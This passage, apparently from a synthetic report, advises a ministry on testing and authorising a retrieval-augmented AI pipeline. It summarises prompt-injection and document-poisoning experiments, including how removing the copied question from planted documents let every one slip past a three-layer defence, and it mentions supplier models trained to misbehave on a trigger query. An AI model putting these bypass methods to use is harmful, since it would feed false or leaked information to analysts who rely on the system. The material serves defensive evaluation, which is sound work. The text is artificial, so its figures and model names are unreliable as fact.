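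| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (markers that separate trusted from untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| PIGuard (a small model that looks for injections) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
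| MELON (a second run without the user's request, to see whether the same actions recur) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are the most useful warning for a ministry because a tester who used only the fixed attack would have passed the model. That attack never worked, even with no defence, but the adaptive attack worked in 75% of scenarios, typically after about 58 queries.

People did even better than the search program in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. Of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the program had one run, but it is still a good reason to have skilled testers work alongside the scripts.

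The attackers in these experiments had advantages that the contractor lacks. In the tests of filters, the attacking program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The contractor could get some of this feedback by building his own copy of the pipeline, if he knew its components. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When Abdelnabi and colleagues generated 500 new attacks from patterns in their contest, without adapting them, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

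*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest before-and-after result for poisoned documents. Its three-layer defence screens documents at ingestion, ranks retrieved passages by trust, and compares answers from three language models made by different companies. On Natural Questions, the defence cut the success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* attack from 79% to 1%.

They then attacked their own defence. Its first layer relied on spotting the target question copied at the top of each planted document. When they left out the question and added a plausible title, without changing the false statements, all 500 test documents got past that layer. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA the figures were 85% and 86%.

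The other two layers failed to compensate because they depended on the same poisoned passages. When all the retrieved text was planted, the three models' agreement reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. An official reviewing a three-layer design should therefore ask whether one planted document can mislead all the layers. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that answering from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, gives more independence than using models from several vendors.

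Some evidence favours layered defences. In the second phase of the email contest, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on, although participants knew which defences they faced. Nasr and colleagues, however, report that their attacks kept working when they combined several filters. The results may differ partly because the search program could see the assistant's answers and the contestants couldn't. The two projects also used different detectors. The contest's organisers changed many things at once for the second phase, so the result doesn't show which layer mattered, but it does suggest that combined defences can hold for weeks against people with limited feedback.

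In "plan-then-execute" designs, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of the 12 defences they tested because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios, and noted that such designs suit a limited set of tasks. For a ministry that connects its pipeline to other tools, a design that makes an attack impossible is better evidence than a filter with a low measured attack success rate. Such a design wouldn't stop a false repair date, because the date changes the answer without changing the plan.

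### What the test report should state

A success rate means little without the conditions behind it. Xu and colleagues propose a minimum card for reporting any RAG attack or defence, and the ministry could require one for every attack path. This is how it might look for hidden instructions in the contractor's documents, with invented results:

| Item on the card | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Where the attack acts, its aim and its target | Stored documents; make the model follow an order; 30 known questions |
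| Attacker's knowledge and access | Knows the filter's design; can submit files; has no account |
| Budget | 300 documents over two weeks |
| System tested | Version numbers and settings of every component |
| Assumptions | No more than one planted document among five results |
| Adaptivity | Testers rewrote the documents after each failure |
| Utility | 188 of 200 ordinary questions answered correctly, compared with 191 without the filter |
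| Delay | 0.4 seconds added to each answer |
| Uncertainty | No successes; upper bound 1% if attempts are independent, about 5% after correcting for repeated wordings |

The utility entry matters because a filter can lower the attack rate while making the system worse at ordinary work, as PIGuard did. For attacks that extract documents, the card should also give the share of the store recovered and the number of queries it took.

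Suppliers' brochures are most likely to leave the adaptivity entry blank. Xu and colleagues found that few RAG defences had been tested against attackers who knew about them, with RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. They recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except its secrets, such as keys. *RAGuard* (2026), a paper on a two-layer defence, limits its claims to the kind of poisoning it tested and names tests against *PoisonedRAG* and FlippedRAG as the most important next step. A ministry should give more credit to a clear statement of limits like this than to an unexplained 0%.

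### Criteria for the authorising official

ANSSI recommends an audit before production but gives no pass mark, so the ministry has to set its own. It should do so before the test begins, or the people who want the system will be tempted to fit the criteria to the results. A workable set would be:

| Decision | Findings |
|---|---|
| Block ingestion | An account receives text it may not read. Someone takes over a server without credentials. An answer can send data to an unapproved address. The pipeline accepts chunks without labels. The team can't remove a canary document from every known copy. The tested versions differ from production, or nobody tested one of the main attack paths. |
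| Permit ingestion with compensating controls | Planted text sometimes changes an answer. One account can copy most of what it may read. A software flaw has no fix, but only a few administrators can reach it. |
| Accept the remaining risk in writing | A new wording might beat the model. Harmless documents might combine into a secret that nobody foresaw. A cleared user might copy an answer by hand. A later method might decode stolen embeddings. |

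The first row is strict, even if 59 of the 60 forbidden pairs pass, because an ordinary user can repeat the failure without any skill, nobody can undo the disclosure, and developers can fix the rule exactly. If the tool is urgently needed, it would be safer for the official to leave out the affected group of documents than to waive the criterion, provided the developers have found the cause and shown that it affects nothing else.

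A compensating control has to work while the original flaw is still there. Suppose the model follows a planted instruction in one attempt out of five. If the pipeline displays only plain text and has no connected tools, the instruction can't make it send data out, although it can still distort the answer. The testers should confirm this by leaving the flaw in place and trying to send out a canary string. Each control also needs a named owner and an end date, because a temporary measure that nobody owns tends to become permanent.

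Written acceptance should be specific enough for a later reader to tell whether it still applies. In the earlier example, planted documents changed the answer in 90 of 600 attempts, or 15%. The official might write:

> Planted documents may give analysts false information. Testers achieved this in 90 of 600 attempts. Analysts must check any date against the repair schedule before moving a patrol, and the head of operations is responsible for this control. Acceptance of this risk ends on 31 March, or earlier if the model or the document sources change.

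A general statement that "residual risk is low" would leave out the rate, the person responsible and the conditions that end the acceptance.

### Loading documents in stages

Passing the test on invented documents should permit a first batch of real ones, since real files will contain faults that the synthetic corpus lacked. A sensible order starts with the documents whose exposure would do least harm:

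| Stage | Documents | First users | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthetic corpus | Testers | All blocking findings repaired and retested |
| 2 | Real unclassified documents | Volunteers from several offices | Labels survive real scans, and a practice deletion removes every copy |
| 3 | CONFIDENTIAL, in small batches | People entitled to read everything loaded so far | No canary in the wrong account or log |
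| 4 | SECRET, in small batches | As in stage 3 | The same, plus a review of who read what |
| 5 | TOP SECRET, in small batches | As in stage 3 | The same, plus renewed approval from the official |

Within each level, the ministry can first load documents that belong to no compartment, then those in LANTERN, then those in MERIDIAN. If the first users are allowed to read the whole store, a retrieval mistake won't show them anything they aren't cleared to see. The ministry can then admit users with less access a few at a time while staff watch the canaries. If it admitted everyone at once, the first mistake could expose the whole batch to hundreds of people.

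Weeks without an incident at a low stage are weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to attack a store of canteen menus and public notices, and it might prefer to wait for more sensitive documents. The official should ask for the results of checks and shouldn't count time without an incident as a passed check.

Sampling isn't enough for labels either. If staff inspect 300 chunks from LANTERN and find no wrong label, up to 1% of its roughly 90,000 chunks, or about 900, could still be labeled wrong. Software should compare every chunk's label with the records system, and people can then inspect a sample for mistakes in the records themselves.

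Each stage is also harder to reverse than the one before, because the copies in backups and logs are more sensitive. Small batches limit the clean-up. If a fault appears after the team has ingested 500 reports, tracing the roughly 25,000 chunks is tedious but feasible.

### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies only to the system the testers attacked, so six kinds of change should trigger a new test on the test copy before they reach production.

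| Change | What it can alter | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, its settings or its prompt | How the model responds to planted text | Hidden orders and false evidence, with new attacks as well as saved ones |
| Embedding model | Which chunks come back, and what stolen embeddings reveal | Poisoning, inversion, and deletion of the old index |
| Parser or splitter | Hidden text and classification markings | Labels across the whole synthetic corpus |
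| Permissions | Who can read what | Every pair of account and group, and removal of a user |
| New document source | Who can plant text | Planted documents sent by that route |
| New tool or display program | How text can leave | Every output test for that component |

Changing the model can greatly raise or lower the share of attacks that succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Changing a setting can also matter, as attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning on and 35% with it off.

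Replaying saved attacks takes little effort and can detect when a model has become worse, but passing them isn't enough to permit ingestion. None of the saved attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A ministry that moved from Qwen to Opus and replayed only its old attacks would have recorded a perfect score for a model that contestants had beaten on 13 tasks. The testers also need time to write attacks for the new model.

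New sources and components need to be checked for trustworthiness as well as behaviour. ANSSI recommends assessing how far the organisation can trust each external library and data source on its map. It also warns that an untrusted supplier could train a model to behave unexpectedly when it receives a particular query. A test is unlikely to include that query by chance, so ANSSI suggests auditing such a supplier's model itself or keeping it out of critical uses.

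Some changes make the test bigger. If the ministry adds a third compartment, it needs 24 test accounts to cover every combination of clearance and membership, and there are 12 document groups. The number of pairs of accounts and document groups rises from 108 to 288, and a script that still checks only the original 108 would report success without testing the new compartment.

### One gate or continuous authorisation

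With a single gate, the official makes one decision on one body of evidence, and everyone knows who made it, but the evidence goes out of date. Under continuous authorisation, the official keeps the permission under review as monitoring results come in. This suits a system that changes often, but the official can end up monitoring only what is easy to measure. For example, passing 108 access checks does not show whether a new document contains a hidden instruction.

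American policy combines the two approaches. Special Publication 800-37, NIST's guide to managing security risk, calls the second "ongoing authorization". Under the 2018 revision, a system qualifies only after an initial authorisation based on a complete review, and only if the organisation has a monitoring programme. Later reviews can follow a schedule or respond to an event, such as a major change. The continuous-monitoring control, CA-7, supplies the evidence for these reviews.

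French guidance is similar. ANSSI describes training, deployment and production as phases in a cycle and recommends security measures in each. It recommends an audit before production, so the recommendation applies again when a system goes back through the cycle with a new model.

The ministry would do best to require a passed test before ingesting documents at each classification level, then run continuous checks and withdraw permission if they fail. At five seconds a query, a script can ask one question for each of the 108 pairs in nine minutes, so it can run every night. Skilled people should attack the pipeline again after any change listed in the table above, and also at a fixed interval, because new attack methods appear even when the ministry's software stays the same.

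The ministry should also decide in advance what happens when a check fails. If an account receives a forbidden canary, the software can immediately stop answering that account's questions and alert the security officer. If the version numbers in production no longer match the tested ones, the software can refuse new documents until someone explains the difference. False alarms may sometimes cut off analysts during an operation, so the official can allow a named officer to override the stop for a few hours, with a written reason, while the testers find out what went wrong.
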